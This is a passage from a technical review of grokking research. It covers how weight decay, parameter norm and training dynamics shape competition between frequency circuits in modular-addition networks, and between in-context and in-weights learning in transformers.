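Early growth also seemed to matter. A classifier that used each frequency's initial signal and its growth at the fourth step predicted survival with 83.8 percent accuracy. But this may be no better than always predicting that none would survive, which is right 83 to 90 percent of the time if three to five of the 29 frequencies survive.

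### Is there a limited resource?

Ding and colleagues treat the width of the embedding as the resource that circuits compete for. They found that more frequencies survived as they widened it from 16 to 128 values per number. Each frequency needs two dimensions, so all 29 would fit into 58. Networks with 128 dimensions still usually kept no more than five, so the embedding had not literally run out of room.

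They describe weight decay as the constraint on this resource. Without it, all the frequencies survived and the network failed to generalize. As they raised the decay from zero, the number of surviving frequencies gradually fell. This fall is not clear evidence of increasing competition, because without decay even a frequency that the network never uses keeps its initial size and counts as a survivor.

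Decay can also remove frequencies one by one, without any rivalry between them. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derived equations for the early training of a two-layer network with weight decay. In each neuron, a frequency has three parts, one in the weights for each input number and one in the output weights. If the three parts have the same size, a, and their phases match, the equations reduce to

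da/dt = Ca² − λa

where C is a positive constant that depends on the training data. As in a chain of three weights, a frequency grows only if it starts above a minimum size, here λ/C. But no other frequency appears in the equation. A higher λ raises the minimum size for all of them, so fewer survive.

When Wang and colleagues trained a network of 2,000 neurons on addition modulo 113, most neurons shrank towards zero. A few grew, and each of these concentrated on a small number of frequencies. The equations cover only the early part of training, and Ding and colleagues used a network with more layers and trained it with AdamW. Still, the equations show that a falling number of survivors is not by itself evidence of competition. *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization* (2026) also reports that strong weight decay concentrated a network's neurons on a few frequencies, while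 a different penalty produced a cluster of about ten neurons for each of 48 frequencies.

### Helping and hindering pairs

Ding and colleagues also fitted equations to the signals during training. They began with a Lotka–Volterra model, in which the effect of one species on another depends on the product of their populations. The model fitted closely, but with 29 frequencies, the equation for each one contains 435 such products. When they used the model to predict whole trajectories, errors accumulated and the calculation became unstable.

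A simpler linear model worked better:

dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ αᵢⱼxⱼ + bᵢ

Here xᵢ is the signal of frequency i. Frequency j helps frequency i grow if αᵢⱼ is positive and hinders it if αᵢⱼ is negative. The model still fitted well when Lasso regularization set most of the coefficients to zero. Some of the remaining coefficients were positive and others negative, so even if the model is right, the frequencies do not only compete.

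A good fit does not establish the mechanism, though. At the default settings of η = 0.01 and λ = 0.5, weight decay removes 0.5 percent of a weight per step, and therefore about 1 percent of a signal, which is a squared quantity. A frequency that receives no gradient follows dx/dt = −0.01x, a linear equation with no interaction term. Since most frequencies die out, ordinary decay may account for much of the fit.

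The linear model also differs from a Lotka–Volterra species model, in which a rival has no effect on a population of zero. A negative coefficient in the linear model can push a signal below zero, even though the signal is a square and cannot be negative. Ding and colleagues fitted the equations only to the first 1,000 steps, because by then the gradient on the embedding had become negligible and weight decay dominated.

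### Several frequencies work better than one

Frequencies also depend on one another. When Ding and colleagues kept only one frequency in a trained network's embedding, the network could not do the task. With two, its loss was still high, and with three it was close to zero.

The network can sometimes manage with fewer than three frequencies. In further experiments, the researchers removed frequencies from the embedding before training instead of afterwards. Starting with only the frequency that had become strongest in an earlier run, the network regrew others and ended up with four. Starting with the two strongest from that run, it reached a loss of about 10⁻⁷ with just those two. Starting with two random frequencies, it did less well, and at least three were present at the end. Missing frequencies seem to grow back when the existing ones leave too much error. A good enough set of frequencies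 can therefore keep others from forming, which is different from shrinking ones that are already established.

He and colleagues measured how much combining frequencies lowers the loss in networks they built by hand to add modulo 23. Each network had 128 neurons with weights of a fixed size. The loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.60 with two, 0.029 with four, about 3 × 10⁻⁸ with eight, and about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ with all 11.

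The waves of the trigonometric method cancel better on wrong answers when the method uses more frequencies. With a single frequency at strength 1, the correct logit exceeds the highest wrong logit by 0.037. If all 11 frequencies split that strength equally, the gap is 1.045, about 28 times as large.

Varma and colleagues' Theorem D.4 doesn't apply to frequencies, because it assumes that all the circuits produce the same training logits. Spreading strength across more frequencies improves the logits, but in a deep network it also requires more parameter norm, so the best number of frequencies depends on both effects.

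### The race inside each neuron

He et al. found a clearer case of a race between frequencies within single neurons. They trained a two-layer network with 512 neurons on the full table for addition modulo 23. Each neuron started with a random mixture of the 11 frequencies and ended with one. Their analysis of this assumes small starting weights, neurons that square their input, and no weight decay.

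For one frequency in one neuron, let α be its size in the input weights and β its size in the output weights. The mismatch D is the difference between the output phase and twice the input phase. The sizes then follow

dα/dt ≈ 2pαβ cos D

dβ/dt ≈ pα² cos D

where p is the modulus. Training also drives D towards zero. Frequencies with well-matched phases grow faster, and larger sizes speed up both the growth and the matching. He and colleagues proved that if all the frequencies in a neuron start at the same size, the one with the smallest mismatch very probably wins. If their sizes differ, a larger start helps too.

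The equations contain no interaction between frequencies, but one frequency can still come to dominate because a small head start widens as both grow. Suppose that the phases match and that α is √2 times β, a ratio that the equations then preserve. The equations reduce to dβ/dt = 2pβ². If one frequency starts at a size of 1.1 and another at 1, in arbitrary units, the second has reached only 10 by the time the first reaches 110. The ratio between them has risen from 1.1 to 11, although neither has shrunk. In a real network, the approximation breaks down once the weights are large enough to affect the error.

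Wang and colleagues tested how much such interactions matter. They trained 50 neurons on addition modulo 7, then ran simplified equations, in which neurons do not affect each other, from the same starting weights. About half of the trained neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the simplified equations predicted that frequency correctly for 93 percent of them. Random guessing would be right about a third of the time, since there are three possible frequencies.

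But a neuron does not always settle on one frequency. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, proved that a single ReLU neuron trained without weight decay can become permanently inactive or memorize one sum. Its weights are then spread equally over all the frequencies, and this happens with positive probability from random starting weights. A single neuron could not learn the whole addition table anyway, so the result limits the theory of the race but is weak evidence about wide networks.

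A frequency that loses in one neuron can still survive in others. All 11 frequencies survived in He and colleagues' 512-neuron network. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) also found that neurons were spread almost evenly across all possible frequencies.

### Three stages of grokking

In their analysis of grokking, He and colleagues introduce weight decay. They trained the same kind of network on 75 percent of the pairs, with λ = 2, and divided the run into three stages.

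1. **Memorization** lasts until about step 2,200. The network first learns pairs that appear in the training set in both orders, and its accuracy on the other training pairs drops to zero. It then memorizes those as well. Within each neuron, all the frequencies grow, but at different speeds. The result is a distorted version of the final solution that fits only the training pairs and their mirror images.
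2. **The first generalization stage** lasts until about step 10,000. The leading frequency in each neuron keeps growing while weight decay prunes the others, and test loss falls sharply. The average norm of the weights is still rising.
3. **The second generalization stage** is a slow cleanup. The training loss is close to zero, so weight decay dominates and the norm falls. Test accuracy gradually reaches 100 percent.

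In the second stage, the losing frequencies shrank while the total norm grew, whereas the total norm fell in Nanda and colleagues' transformer. Pruning therefore doesn't require the total norm to fall, and the losing frequencies' norm did not simply move to the winning ones.

The pruning happens roughly as fast as it would under weight decay alone. If the learning rate was 0.0001, as in the paper's other experiments, a weight with no gradient would keep about 21 percent of its size over the 7,800 steps of the second stage.

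This stage comes closer to displacement than the race does, because the losing frequencies had grown before they shrank. The growth of the leading frequencies probably contributed to that shrinkage by reducing the training error, which left the others with too little gradient to offset their decay. But He and colleagues inferred the roles of the two forces from the curves and did not remove a leading frequency to see whether the others recovered. The pruning also occurs within neurons that remain active, unlike the removal of whole memorizing neurons that Doshi and colleagues observed.

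### Interaction through the remaining error

The shared embedding is a likely reason why the networks of Ding and colleagues kept so few frequencies. Every neuron reads it, so a frequency that becomes strong there gains an advantage in all the neurons at once. Separate competition between frequencies within each neuron cannot explain the result. If each of the 100 neurons in the first hidden layer had settled on one of the 29 frequencies at random, only about one frequency would have been missing on average.

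Frequencies can also affect each other through the training error. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes two-layer networks trained from very small weights on squared error, without weight decay. Neurons in these networks interact only through the remaining error. Dormant neurons develop independently until one becomes large enough to affect the output. The active neurons then adjust together to reduce the error, which changes how much further the dormant ones could reduce it by growing. On modular addition, the network learns frequencies one at a time, in decreasing order of the size of their Fourier coefficients.

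Neurons mostly compete to become active, and more than one can succeed, but Kunin and colleagues note that an active neuron can become dormant again while the active neurons adjust. That would be displacement that doesn't require weight decay.

In *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, Tian (2025) found that neurons in two-layer networks first learn features independently and interact only later. Once the network has learned some of the frequencies, the gradient pushes neurons only towards the missing ones. The theory also predicts that neurons with similar outputs push each other apart, so competition is strongest between those neurons. Different frequencies reduce different parts of the error.

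This separation depends partly on the squared-error loss that Tian uses. Under cross-entropy, the gradient for a training example shrinks once the network gives the correct answer a high probability, whichever frequencies produced it. A few strong frequencies can therefore reduce the gradient that strengthens the others.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* tested whether neurons in a grokked network go unused because others have taken over. In a network trained on addition modulo 31, about 84 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer ended up with very small output weights. When the researchers rescaled the gradients so that every neuron in the layer received a gradient of the same size, no neuron ended up nearly unused, and the effective number of neurons, calculated from their output weights, rose from 154 to 254. The network still used the trigonometric method, and its parameter norm stayed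 within a few percent of the original.

A shortage of norm was therefore not the reason the neurons had gone unused. The same change also spread the computation over more neurons when the researchers introduced it after grokking, without lowering test accuracy. An established circuit did not prevent other neurons from contributing once their gradients were large enough relative to their decay.

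## Does generalization replace memorization without weight decay?

Experiments that vary the strength of weight decay usually find a middle range in which networks generalize. For example, the 12,000-weight network in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* grokked in 20 percent of runs at λ = 0, 27 percent at 0.01, 90 percent at 0.1 and none at 1. The paper treats differences of less than about 30 percentage points between sets of ten runs as noise, so the rise to 90 percent and the fall to zero are clear, but the increase from 20 to 27 percent could be noise.

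Single runs are even less reliable. Increasing the number of processor threads from one to four affects only the order in which the computer adds and rounds numbers, yet it changed the outcome for 49 of 300 random seeds, while the overall success rate barely changed. A single network that generalizes without decay, or fails to, is therefore weak evidence about whether decay is necessary.

### Decay and delay

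In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) measured how weight decay affects the delay between fitting the training examples and generalizing. They trained a four-layer network on 20 percent of the pairs for addition modulo 97, using gradient descent with momentum. They ran each setting three times, for up to 400,000 steps per run. The last column multiplies the mean delay by the weight decay coefficient λ.

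| λ | Runs that grokked | Mean delay in steps | Delay × λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | none within the run | – |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 | 19 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 | 22 |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 | 23 |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 | 25 |
| 0.002 | 0 of 3 | training examples not fitted | – |

The product changes little while λ grows twentyfold, so the delay is roughly proportional to 1/λ, as in Kim's theory. If the same rule held at λ = 0.00001, the network would need about 2.2 million steps, more than five times the length of the run. The failure at this weakest setting is therefore not evidence that the network needs a minimum amount of weight decay. At 0.002, the network failed because decay that strong kept it from fitting its training data.

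Other networks follow the rule less closely. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, raising λ from 0.01 to 0.1 cut the time to generalization from 10,100 steps to 2,300, a factor of 4.4 instead of the expected 10. At λ = 0.3 and above, the weights shrank to almost nothing and accuracy stayed at chance. Manir and Rupa's transformer, trained with AdamW, grokked in every run from λ = 0.1 to λ = 5, but the delay before generalization both rose and fell as λ increased.

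Within the middle range of decay strengths, weight decay mainly affects how quickly the network generalizes. If the delay is proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the decay strength, it becomes infinite at λ = 0, so a network without decay would never generalize unless something else moved it towards the general solution. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, none of five networks generalized within 15,000 epochs without decay, while all five did at each decay strength tested from 0.0001 to 0.003.

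### The norm at the moment of grokking

Weight decay might set the delay before generalization because the network has to shrink to a particular norm first. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) made this idea influential. As *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it, networks generalize in a region of moderate norm, and either weight decay or rescaling the starting weights can move them there.

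Manir and Rupa recorded the root-mean-square norm (the parameter norm divided by the square root of the number of weights) at grokking in six networks, with one run each. It averaged 0.0219 across the five networks with a width of 512, with a standard deviation of 0.0032. The sixth network, which was half as wide, grokked at 0.0695.

They interpret this as a threshold that depends on a network's width and not on its architecture or optimizer. But the values ranged from 0.0160 with λ = 5 to 0.0254 with λ = 1, both for the same transformer design. Stronger decay apparently lowered the norm at which the network generalized, which a fixed threshold doesn't explain.

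The time to reach a given norm can also vary widely. At the same λ, a network with ReLU neurons took 180,000 steps to generalize and one with GELU neurons, a smoother type, took 54,000, although their norms at grokking were 0.0219 and 0.0236. (The paper's larger ratio of 6.9 compares networks with different λ.)

In one of *Omnigrok*'s examples outside arithmetic, the late improvement in test accuracy looks more like simple recovery from a bad start than like one circuit replacing another. A network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, showed delayed generalization when its starting weights were more than four times their usual size and it saw only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) examined this network's final layer separately from the features that feed it. Before test accuracy rose, the features were getting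 worse and the final layer was overfitting. Under standard training, the delay disappeared.

### Generalization without an L2 penalty

In *When Data Falls Short*, the networks that generalized without weight decay, while their norms rose, were trained to match a network that had already grokked. Without this teacher, a network trained with Adam and no decay on 30 percent of the pairs did not grok in 15,000 iterations. The paper presents its results as a refutation of the idea that grokking needs weight decay. They show that a network can do without decay if a teacher supplies the general solution, but leave open whether it would find this solution alone.

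Truong and colleagues describe stronger counterexamples. Golechha found grokking on MNIST and on IMDb, a set of film reviews, without weight decay, even as the parameter norm rose, and concluded that norm merely correlates with generalization. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo and colleagues produced grokking with penalties that favor sparse or low-rank weights instead of small ones, and the norm often grew while these networks generalized. They also found that depth can produce grokking without any explicit penalty.

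These results are evidence against the claim that the parameter norm has to fall. They are weaker evidence against the broader account that training penalizes some kind of complexity, since sparsity and rank penalties do that too. Grokking without any penalty is harder to explain under either account.

Kumar and colleagues attribute such cases to slow feature learning. They analyzed two-layer networks that learned a polynomial by plain gradient descent, and found that scaling up a network's output lets it fit the training data before its features have changed much. Chou and colleagues tested a strict version of this idea, in which features hardly change until grokking begins. In networks trained on three grokking tasks, they measured the fewest dimensions that kept the representations of different answers separate. About 5 to 50 percent of the total improvement in this measure on test inputs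 came before test accuracy started to rise, so feature learning was slow but had already begun.

Gning and Dohmatob's model shows when slow learning is enough for generalization without weight decay. If the one informative input, called the core feature, has a weak signal, ε, the model learns it over a time proportional to 1/ε, long after it has fitted the noise inputs. When the training examples outnumber the noise inputs, memorization leaves some error, which keeps strengthening the model's use of the core feature until the model generalizes. When there are more noise inputs than examples, the model can use them to remove all the error, leaving none to strengthen its use of the core feature. Without weight decay, accuracy then stays at chance.

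In this model, generalization depends on whether memorization leaves any error that learning the rule can reduce. Weight decay maintains such an error by continually weakening the memorized answers. Having too few weights to memorize everything also leaves an error. A similar condition may hold for larger networks, but their features, unlike this model's, are not fixed in advance.

### When rounding stops learning

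Cross-entropy loss can reach zero on a computer, although it never does in exact arithmetic. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that this is why networks so often fail to grok without weight decay.

Softmax turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. In the usual 32-bit format, adding a number smaller than about 0.00000012 to 1 leaves exactly 1, so a wrong answer whose logit is about 16 below the correct one can be lost from the sum. If all the wrong answers are lost, the correct answer gets a probability of exactly 1, and the gradient on its logit becomes zero. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

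A network without weight decay tends to move towards this point. Once it has fitted its training examples, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all its logits, without changing any prediction. Prieto and colleagues found that gradients after fitting pointed strongly in the direction that scales up the logits.

They tested the explanation in several ways, mainly with a network that had two hidden layers of 200 neurons and learned addition modulo 113. With enough training data, networks without weight decay began to generalize, then stopped when softmax collapse set in. They stopped later with 64-bit numbers, for which collapse requires a gap of about 36 between logits. Setting the gradients for the correct answers to zero by hand stopped generalization in much the same way.

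They also replaced softmax with a function called StableMax, which uses x + 1 instead of eˣ for positive logits and 1/(1 − x) for negative ones. With 40 percent of the pairs, the ordinary network had remained at chance, but the network with StableMax grokked without any regularization, and its norm rose substantially. In another experiment, they removed the part of each gradient that only scaled up the logits, and the network generalized without first overfitting.

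This gives weight decay the role of keeping the logits small enough for the computer to calculate a gradient, which has little to do with choosing between circuits. The interventions act directly on collapse, so they are strong evidence that it can block grokking, but the evidence that decay does nothing else is weaker. StableMax also changes the loss, making its gradient fade much more slowly as the logits grow. And in *When Data Falls Short*, networks trained with StableMax but without decay or a teacher still failed to grok in 15,000 iterations with 30 percent of the pairs. Avoiding collapse may not be enough when data are scarcer, or the runs may have been too short.

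### Does gradient descent prefer efficient circuits by itself?

Varma and colleagues propose that grokking can happen without weight decay because gradient descent is itself biased towards efficient solutions. If so, weight decay strengthens an existing bias, and the generalizing circuit could still replace the memorizing one without it.

The reply has some mathematical support. In simple models, training on cross-entropy alone gradually turns the weights towards the direction with the largest margin for a given norm, even as the norm grows without limit. A rising norm and the success of StableMax are therefore both compatible with the reply.

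But the bias can be extremely slow. Under plain gradient descent, the gradient from a training example shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−margin). In a simple linear model, reaching a margin of 20 therefore takes about 22,000 times as long as reaching a margin of 10, and 32-bit rounding may stop the margin from growing before then. This could explain why the bias seems too weak to produce grokking in many standard set-ups. Adam speeds up the late steps, but it scales each weight's update separately, so it is not necessarily biased toward the smallest parameter norm.

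The margin argument also doesn't cover networks trained on squared error, such as those of Kumar and colleagues, because the gradient of squared error falls to zero once the outputs reach their targets. Any bias towards generalization must then come from something else, such as the starting weights. Nanda and colleagues mention another candidate, the slingshot mechanism of Thilak and colleagues. This is an instability in training that may implicitly regularize the network.

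The reply that gradient descent itself favors efficient circuits is plausible for networks trained on cross-entropy, but it makes the efficiency account harder to test, because any case of generalization without weight decay can be attributed to this hidden bias. A better test is ungrokking, in which a network that has learned the rule returns to memorizing when trained further on a small dataset, where memorizing is more efficient. If gradient descent alone favors the more efficient circuit, this should happen even without weight decay. If the network keeps the rule indefinitely, the bias is too weak to replace weight decay.

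### Holding the norm fixed

Truong and colleagues separated the effect of the norm from that of weight decay by controlling the norm directly. They first trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 59 without controlling the norm, using AdamW with weight decay λ = 1. The norm rose during memorization and then fell, and was about 55 when test accuracy reached 90 percent. This value varied by only 1 to 2 percent as the training set grew from 30 to 65 percent of the pairs, but stronger decay lowered it, from 63 at λ = 0.3 to 49 at λ = 3.

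In the main experiment, once the network had memorized its training examples, all its weights were multiplied by a common factor after every step to keep the norm at a chosen multiple of its natural value at grokking. Each condition had 16 runs, with starting weights and training data matched across conditions. The table gives the results for a learning rate of 0.001.

| Norm relative to the natural value | Median steps to generalization |
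|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

The networks grokked at every one of these norms, so generalization doesn't require a particular value. But a norm about 50 percent higher made it take 19 times as long. If ρ is the norm relative to its natural value, the time to generalization was proportional to

e^(αρ), with α ≈ 7.5

Each increase of 0.1 in ρ therefore roughly doubles the time. The same exponent fitted four moduli between 41 and 71, although the time grew more slowly than the formula predicts at the highest norms. In one low-norm case, with modulus 31 and the norm held at 0.85 of its natural value, the network did not grok before the run ended, perhaps because the norm was too small for the solution.

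The norm had this effect only if it stayed high or low. When Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights only once, to between 0.7 and 1.3 times the natural value, training soon restored the norm, and the time to generalization stayed within about 15 percent of normal. Starting from smaller weights didn't speed up grokking either. This conflicts with *Omnigrok*, which the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still credits with showing that the initial norm can induce or eliminate grokking.

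The experiment is also evidence against the proposal that the effective learning rate matters and the norm itself does not. The size of a given step relative to the weights differs by a factor of only 1.5 between the lowest and highest norms tested. Raising the learning rate eightfold sped up generalization by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2, so the effective learning rate can account for only a small part of the 19-fold range.

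Run length also affected the conclusions. The same researchers had earlier concluded that a high norm prevents grokking. At the highest norm and a learning rate of 0.001, no network grokked in the first 20,000 steps, but most had grokked by step 30,000. Reports that networks "never" grok without weight decay may also be based on runs that were too short.

### A real norm budget

Holding the norm fixed almost completely cancels weight decay. At these settings, decay multiplies the weight matrices by 0.999 at each step, and the rescaling immediately scales them back up. If the data loss then enlarges some weights, the rescaling shrinks all the others to keep the total constant. One circuit's growth therefore takes norm from the rest of the network, as the competition account describes. Ordinary weight decay does not require this tradeoff.

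The networks still generalized, so fixing the parameter norm can replace penalizing it. This fits the efficiency account, because at a fixed norm, a circuit that produces larger logits has lower data loss. But the result doesn't show that a norm constraint drives generalization in ordinary training, where the norm of these same networks falls while they grok. Efficiency alone doesn't predict the exponential delay, and Truong and colleagues leave its derivation to future work.

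The researchers also didn't manipulate any circuit. The embedding concentrated on a few frequencies while the norm fell, but this is a correlation in time. They didn't measure how the fixed norm was divided between memorizing and generalizing weights, or whether memorized answers survived after test accuracy rose. An experiment could delete the key frequencies while holding the norm fixed. If memorization then returned, that would be evidence that the generalizing circuit had been suppressing it.

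They also argue that weight decay cannot reach the slow, high-norm states, which would mean that the long delays come from the norm and not from weak regularization. Their own measurements cast doubt on this. A freely trained network with λ = 0.3 grokked at a norm of 63, the same norm as a network held at 1.15 times the natural value. On sparse parity, they found that weaker decay reproduces the effect of a high norm.

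Normalization layers change the result. Truong and colleagues repeated the experiment on a small attention network, with and without layer normalization. Without layer normalization, the time to generalization again grew exponentially with the norm, with an exponent of about 15 instead of 7.5. With layer normalization, the scale of most weights no longer affected the output, so the total norm at grokking varied widely, and limiting it would do little to constrain the function the network computes. Only the output matrix, which follows the last normalization layer and sets the size of the logits, had a consistent norm at grokking. Even holding that norm above its usual value delayed generalization by at most a factor of about two.

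### Weight decay that doesn't lead to generalization

Weight decay can also fail to produce grokking at a strength that normally works. *Grokking Can Be Steered* trained networks on addition modulo 31 with several learning rules, all with λ = 0.001. Some of these rules replace the gradient of the data loss with another signal. Feedback alignment, for example, uses fixed random weights to carry the error backwards through the network. Networks fitted the training examples but stayed near zero test accuracy for 15,000 epochs under three of the rules: feedback alignment, a variant of it, and a rule that keeps only the sign of each gradient.

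The proposed reason is that a learning signal other than a true loss gradient can push the weights in directions that don't change the training outputs. With a true loss gradient, only weight decay acts in these directions. If the other signal pushes with a constant strength b, the weights shrink in these directions only until decay balances the push, at a size of b/λ, where λ is the decay coefficient.

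The cleanest comparison is between two artificial update rules that add a random component of the same relative size to the gradient. Networks grokked when the component's direction was redrawn at every step, so that the additions largely cancelled, but only memorized when the direction stayed fixed throughout training. Networks also grokked when the fixed-direction component shrank as the training loss fell.

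The norm of the weights in these directions was about 30 at the start of training. By the end, it averaged between 5 and 9 for the rules that led to grokking and between 26 and 135 for the others. Within a single rule, though, this norm does not reliably predict grokking. Networks trained with ordinary gradients and λ = 0.0001 all grokked, even though their norm was still 31 at epoch 300, higher than in some networks that went on to memorize. Comparing the two artificial rules supports the idea that decay must be able to remove unneeded weights. For feedback alignment, a poor learning signal may also have kept the generalizing circuit from forming.

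Wang and colleagues describe weight decay as a survival threshold for frequencies, because the minimum starting size in their equations rises with λ. This explains why the network fails at high decay, when no frequency survives, but not why it fails without decay. With no decay the minimum is zero, so every frequency should be able to grow, yet their network got none of the unseen sums right.

Their experiment also distinguishes learning to generalize from removing memorized answers. They trained a network on 80 percent of the input pairs for addition modulo 113 and gave 10 percent of the training examples random answers.

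| λ | True training answers | Random training answers | Unseen sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | learned | learned | all wrong |
| 0.0001 | learned | learned | nearly all right |
| 0.0005 | learned | forgotten | mostly right |
| 0.001 | training fails | training fails | training fails |

With weight decay at λ = 0.0001, the network generalized but kept its memorized answers. Removing those answers took stronger weight decay than getting the network to generalize.

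## Does weight decay choose between circuits in larger models?

Some of the clearest evidence outside arithmetic comes from transformers that can label an image using either the labeled examples in the prompt (in-context learning) or associations stored during training (in-weights learning).

### Examples in the prompt or stored associations

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained 12-layer transformers on handwritten characters from 1,600 classes, with 20 images per class. Each prompt contained eight labeled images followed by an unlabeled one. Three of the eight belonged to the same class as the unlabeled image, so the network could copy their label. It could also memorize the labels, because each class kept the same one throughout training.

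Two tests show which strategy a network uses. In one, the labels of two classes are replaced with 0 and 1 at random for each prompt, so only in-context learning gives the right answer. In the other, no earlier image in the prompt matches the last one, so the network has to recall the label.

In runs of up to 50 million steps, in-context learning appeared first and then faded, while the training loss kept falling and in-weights learning slowly improved. This is roughly the reverse of grokking, because a strategy that works for new labels gives way to one that works only for familiar ones. Adding an L2 penalty slowed the fading, and at some strengths in-context learning lasted until the end of the run and in-weights learning faded instead. When the penalty coefficient was above 0.0001, in-context learning became temporary again, and the network never learned to recall labels.

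Singh and colleagues conclude that the in-context circuit has the lower norm. This fits the efficiency account, since copying a label should need the same norm for any number of classes, while storing each additional association needs more norm. In-context learning also faded more slowly with 12,800 classes, although each class then appeared less often, which could slow in-weights learning by itself. But the experiments measured accuracy and didn't isolate either circuit or measure its norm. The penalty was also part of the loss under Adam, so it didn't penalize squared norm uniformly.

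Something other than norm must favor in-weights learning when there is no penalty. Singh and colleagues suggest that attention, which compares the last image with those in the prompt, never matches them perfectly and so leaves some error that stored labels can remove. If so, the data loss favors in-weights learning and the penalty favors in-context learning, and λ can determine which one lasts. The prediction that λ does not affect the critical dataset size in modular addition relied on both circuits being able to fit the training data equally well.

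The effect also depends on which weights decay. In-context learning still faded when Singh and colleagues applied decay only to the attention layers, but it lasted longer when they applied it only to the image-processing network or only to the layers of neurons between the attention layers. Earlier research had located stored associations in those layers of neurons. The experiment comes close to directly testing the effect of penalizing one mechanism, but it penalized types of layers rather than individual circuits.

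Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, found that a penalty can also have the opposite effect. In their minimal model without a penalty, in-context learning lasts because the attention weight behind it keeps growing, though ever more slowly. With an L2 penalty on that weight, in-context learning fades once the network has memorized the data well enough. As in the two-circuit example, the circuits interact through the shared gradient, and memorization leaves too little error to offset the decay. Nguyen and Reddy caution that the effect of regularization on each sub-circuit is hard to disentangle in a full transformer.

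Circuits may also compete for space in the residual stream, the channel that carries information between layers. In wider networks, in-context learning reached a higher peak and faded more slowly. Singh and colleagues then trained networks on data that only one of the strategies could solve. Greater width consistently helped in-weights learning but not in-context learning. They infer that width reduces competition for space in the residual stream.

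### Strategies that share a layer

A later study, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), looked inside transformers with only two attention layers, using prompts with two labeled images. The listed training settings include Adam but no weight decay, and in-context learning still appeared and then faded.

The strategy that replaced it was a hybrid. The network recalls which label belongs to the last image, but it can give that label only if the label appears in the prompt, even next to the wrong image. The finished network was 98.7 percent accurate on a test of this ability, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When the prompt didn't contain the right label, the network almost never produced it.

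Both strategies use the second layer to find a label in the prompt and copy it to the output, but they differ in the first layer. For in-context learning, the first layer attaches information about each image to the label that follows it, so the second layer can look for a matching image. For the hybrid strategy, each label attends mainly to itself, and the second layer looks for the label that the network associates with the last image.

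The researchers confirmed this by swapping weights between stages of training. When they put the second layer from the end of training into earlier versions of the network, behavior hardly changed, except in versions from the very start of training. When they froze the first layer partway through training, the balance between the strategies stopped changing.

The shared layer also helps in-context learning develop. Networks trained from scratch on data that required in-context learning made little progress for a long time. Networks learned quickly when they started with the second layer and output weights of a network that had finished ordinary training.

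To check that this help didn't depend on earlier in-context learning, the researchers also took these weights from a network that had only ever learned the hybrid strategy. The weights helped only if that network had seen between about 10 and 32 million training sequences. If a network had fully learned the hybrid strategy, in-context learning did not appear even on ordinary data. In-context learning does not help the hybrid strategy in the same way, since that strategy developed on nearly the same schedule when the researchers blocked in-context learning.

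Singh and colleagues summarize these interactions in a small model:

loss = (E₁ + μ)E₂ + α‖a‖²‖d‖²

E₁ and E₂ are the errors of the in-context and hybrid strategies, and a and d are their unshared parts. The constant μ makes the hybrid strategy better in the long run. The gradient of the last term with respect to a is 2α‖d‖²a, so this term acts like weight decay on one strategy, with a strength that depends on the norm of the other. Ordinary weight decay has no such dependence. The model therefore assumes direct competition without explaining where it comes from.

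When μ = 0 in the model, the faster in-context strategy prevails. This suggested changing the data so that in-context learning would fit them as well as the competing strategy. When the prompt contained the same image as the question, rather than another image of the same class, in-context learning lasted. It also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer network. The data alone can therefore determine which strategy remains.

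### Grokking on film reviews

Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, trained one-layer transformers to classify reviews as positive or negative. To produce grokking, they made the starting weights ten times their usual size and set weight decay to λ = 0.01. On IMDb film reviews, the network fitted the training examples early but stayed near chance on unseen reviews until about step 350,000, when accuracy on those jumped to about 87 percent.

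The delay may mostly be the time it takes to shrink the enlarged starting weights, as in the handwritten-digit example in *Omnigrok*. At the learning rate of 0.001, weight decay alone takes about 230,000 steps to shrink a weight tenfold.

Zhu and colleagues define the critical data size as the smallest number of examples at which a network reaches its eventual accuracy on unseen data. This differs from the point at which two circuits are equally efficient. The transition was much smoother than in modular addition. On IMDb, accuracy was about 67 percent below the critical size and about 80 percent above it. On a larger set of Yelp reviews, removing 90 percent of the training data reduced performance by only about 5 percent.

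The critical size increased with network size. A memorizing circuit might need less norm in a larger network, but the study can't confirm this because it measured accuracy and the norm of the whole network, without identifying circuits.

### Two-step reasoning

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, did trace a circuit in an eight-layer transformer. They trained the model on 40,000 facts about 2,000 invented entities, 20 facts each, and on many conclusions that combine two of these facts. For example, if Ann's employer is Bo and Bo's home town is Caen, then the home town of Ann's employer is Caen. They tested the model on conclusions that were missing from the training data.

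The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. Up to that point, it had never got more than 9.2 percent of the unseen conclusions right. It took about 50 times as many steps to get almost all of them right.

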